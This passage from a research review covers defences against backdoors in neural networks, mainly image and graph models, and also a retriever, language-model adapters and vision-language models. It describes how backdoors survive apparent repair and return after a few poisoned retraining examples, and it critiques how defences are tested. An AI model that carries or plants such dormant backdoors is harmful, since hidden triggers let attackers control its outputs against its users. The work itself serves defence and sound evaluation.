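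The team also looked inside the models. They identified the units that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measured how similarly those units behave in the repaired model and in a clean one. For each layer they calculate

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

where S is a model's similarity to the backdoored model on triggered images. If the similarities are 0.7 for the repaired model, 0.4 for the clean one and 1 for the backdoored one, the result is 0.5. The average over all layers is 0 for a clean model and 1 for an unrepaired one.

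Feature shift tuning, which gives the final layer new random weights, had a high score despite an average attack success rate of only 2.40%. The tuned model's earlier layers apparently still detect the trigger, but the new final layer no longer maps it to the attacker's label. Researchers can calculate this score, but defenders can't because it requires the real trigger and a clean model.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, dealt with adversarial examples more directly. The altered inputs from their first search also fooled clean models. They then used a model repaired with the real trigger as a stand-in for a clean one, and penalised changes that fooled it. The resulting changes raised the attack success rate of repaired models by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models, which is better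 evidence that part of the backdoor had survived.

A graph version of this test would need a definition of a small change. Image researchers can limit how much each pixel changes, but an edge is either present or absent, and adding one can change a node's prediction even in a clean model. The comparison with a clean model would matter at least as much as it does for images, since the GFM-BA attack showed that untampered graph encoders can also have working triggers.

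### Backdoors that return after a little training

Min and colleagues also tested for dormant backdoors by retraining each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. These few were less than 1% of the poisoned images in the original attack, or fewer than 25 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

After every standard repair, including FT-SAM, retraining on a few triggered images quickly brought the backdoor back. Models repaired with the two methods that had looked best, a pruning method and feature shift tuning, returned to an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% and 85%. The ASR stayed low when models that had never been poisoned were retrained the same way, so the few triggered images were not enough to create the backdoor in a clean model. It also stayed low in models repaired by fine-tuning on real triggered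 images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR of these repaired models rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

To explain the difference, the team mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

W_t = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

Setting t to 1 gives the repaired model, and lowering t moves it back towards the backdoored one. After the standard repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once t fell below about 0.5. After repair with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until t was below 0.2. Standard repairs seem to stop changing the weights as soon as the trigger fails, when the backdoor is still easy to recover.

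The team's own method, path-aware minimisation, is meant to push the model further from the backdoored one. It computes each update at a point partway back to the backdoored model, so the trigger has to fail there too. After retraining, the average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet.

These results held up less well against a wider range of attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average ASR was 97.00% and clean accuracy was 90.32%. Their own method, BI-BAU, trains the model on altered images designed to resemble the backdoor's effect.

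| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (ANP) | 17.07% | 51.35% | 86.34% |
| Adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 10.83% | 77.73% | 84.42% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 12.86% | 45.18% | 83.14% |
| BI-BAU | 3.91% | 12.48% | 84.18% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% | 87.35% |

The attack success rate (ASR) after repair is a poor predictor of the ASR after retraining. Adversarial unlearning had a lower ASR than pruning after repair but a much higher one after retraining.

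Even the ideal repair in the last row did not always pass. Its ASR after retraining averaged only 0.4% for eight of the attacks, but was 26.10% for another and 70.80% for Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection. Some of the Refool backdoor may have survived, or Refool's trigger may be one that any model learns quickly. Retraining a never-poisoned model on the same images would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include such a model.

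The length of the retraining matters too. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. Several repairs had cut the ASR to near zero. After one epoch of retraining on five poisoned examples, most of the repaired adapters had an ASR between 92% and 100%, while a never-poisoned model was still at 0%. After a second epoch, the never-poisoned model had also reached 100%, so a two-epoch test would have made even a complete repair look like a failure.

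Some retraining tests don't include a never-poisoned model for comparison. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for example, models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR after training on 50 poisoned samples, and models repaired by the paper's own method regained it more slowly. This shows which repair resists retraining better, but not whether the better one is as resistant as a never-poisoned model.

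Retraining is also a realistic risk for graph models. A social network that repairs a fake-account detector will probably keep updating it with new user reports. If the attacker is still filing false reports, a few of them could restore a dormant backdoor.

### Unlearning the wrong trigger

The retriever experiments in *Backdoor in the Loop* show how a defender who tests only ordinary questions can be misled. A retriever chooses the documents that a language model reads before answering, and this backdoor made it choose unhelpful ones. The paper scores answers by F1, which measures how closely they match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. In the clean fine-tuning test described earlier, five epochs raised the score for ordinary questions in one set from 53.99 to 55.51, but the score for triggered questions barely changed, from 25.62 to 25.46.

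The researchers then planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, and unlearned it, hoping to disrupt the original backdoor as well. On 512 training pairs, the planted trigger made the retriever prefer the chosen document 100% of the time before unlearning and 0% afterwards. However, the original backdoor survived. With its trigger, the score was 28.07 before the procedure and 25.99 afterwards, so the attack was, if anything, slightly stronger.

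The linear example shows how this can happen. Add a feature q for the planted trigger, so that the score is

s = 3x + 6z + c·q

Planting the second backdoor raises c, and unlearning it lowers c again. Both steps use examples that contain the planted trigger but not the original one, so z is 0 and its weight stays at 6. The procedure can weaken the original backdoor only if the two triggers share units. The method was designed for image models, where triggers may share units more often.

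After a defender unlearns a substitute trigger, its failure to work is only weak evidence that the real backdoor is gone. Unlearning GCleaner's substitutes is more likely to remove the real backdoor than unlearning a planted trigger, because Zhang and colleagues search for the substitutes in the suspect model itself. Even so, unlearning the randomly placed substitutes left part of the real backdoor, and a defender without the real trigger could not have detected what remained.

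The search may work better inside the model than on its inputs. Iwahana and colleagues take the representation just before an image model's final layer and, for each class, calculate the smallest shift that would make the model assign every clean image to that class. They treat the class with an unusually small shift as the target, since a backdoor makes that class easier to reach. On CIFAR-10, the calculated shift closely matched the change the real trigger caused. A graph classifier has a similar representation after its readout, so the calculation could be tried there. It might be less reliable with only two classes, because there is no larger group to compare an unusually small shift against.

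### How researchers test backdoor defences

Weak testing is also common outside graph research. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Around 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a model without a backdoor.

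The team also ran more than 3,000 image experiments with about 15 of the defences. Performance depended heavily on the dataset: Neural Attention Distillation was among the best methods on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Some defences damaged models that had no backdoor, and one reduced the clean accuracy of such models to under 4% on CIFAR-100. The researchers used each method's default settings throughout, and they concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be.

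Over ten runs of one experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A single run could make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs, testing on models without a backdoor, and giving every method the same amount of tuning.

### Which checks graph researchers have done

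The table applies six checks to the graph studies.

| Check | Done on graphs? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning tuned as carefully as the new method | No | The protein experiment varied the amount of clean data, but no published test varies the learning rate |
| Attack designed against the defence | Often | GCleaner, GraphNAD, SimGuard, DShield and PRAETORIAN |
| ASR of a never-poisoned model | Sometimes | The 2020 random-subgraph attack, and the RIGBD and DShield papers; missing for GraphNAD and the protein experiment |
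| Variation between runs | Rarely | The encoder study by Luo and colleagues found differences of more than 10 points |
| Clean data separate from test data | Usually, as far as the papers show | GraphNAD took its clean graphs from the test split but probably removed them before testing |
| Retraining after repair | Apparently never | No published test on a repaired graph model |

Adaptive attacks are the best covered of these tests, but an attack may fail only because it is poorly designed. The adaptive attack used to test GraphNAD, for example, targeted only one of the defense's two distillation losses.

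The lack of clean models for comparison matters more. Zhang and colleagues say GCleaner should restore a model to about the level of one trained on the original clean data. Checking this requires the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) as well as its accuracy. The clean model's ASR varies between datasets, so a single threshold such as 10% can't define a successful repair.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. GraphNAD's ASR of 1.49% on PROTEINS equals one graph out of 67. If the test used 67 triggered graphs, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Retraining the model from a different random start could also change the result. The repair clearly lowered the ASR, which had been above 95%, but with so few graphs, a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one works better.

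Separating clean data from test data is simple for molecules or proteins but harder for node classification. A clean node and a test node may be neighbours, and message passing then mixes their features even though the two sets share no nodes. A stricter test would take the clean nodes from a different part of the graph or from another graph.

A retraining test on graphs would also need some adjustment, because the attacker in the protein experiment poisoned only about 45 graphs, and 1% of that is less than one graph. Researchers would have to choose a number, perhaps one to five, and train three models on the same examples: a repaired model, a never-poisoned model and a model repaired with the real trigger. They would need to record the ASR every few steps, because the comparison stops being useful once the never-poisoned model has learned the trigger too.

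A model that relearns the backdoor slowly may still respond to the trigger, so slow relearning would not prove that the backdoor is gone. RIGBD trains a model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. In the linear example, this could change the trigger weight from 6 to −4, whereas a never-poisoned model would have a weight of 0. The repaired model would then take longer than the clean one to relearn the backdoor. Checking whether each model classifies triggered nodes correctly would reveal the difference.
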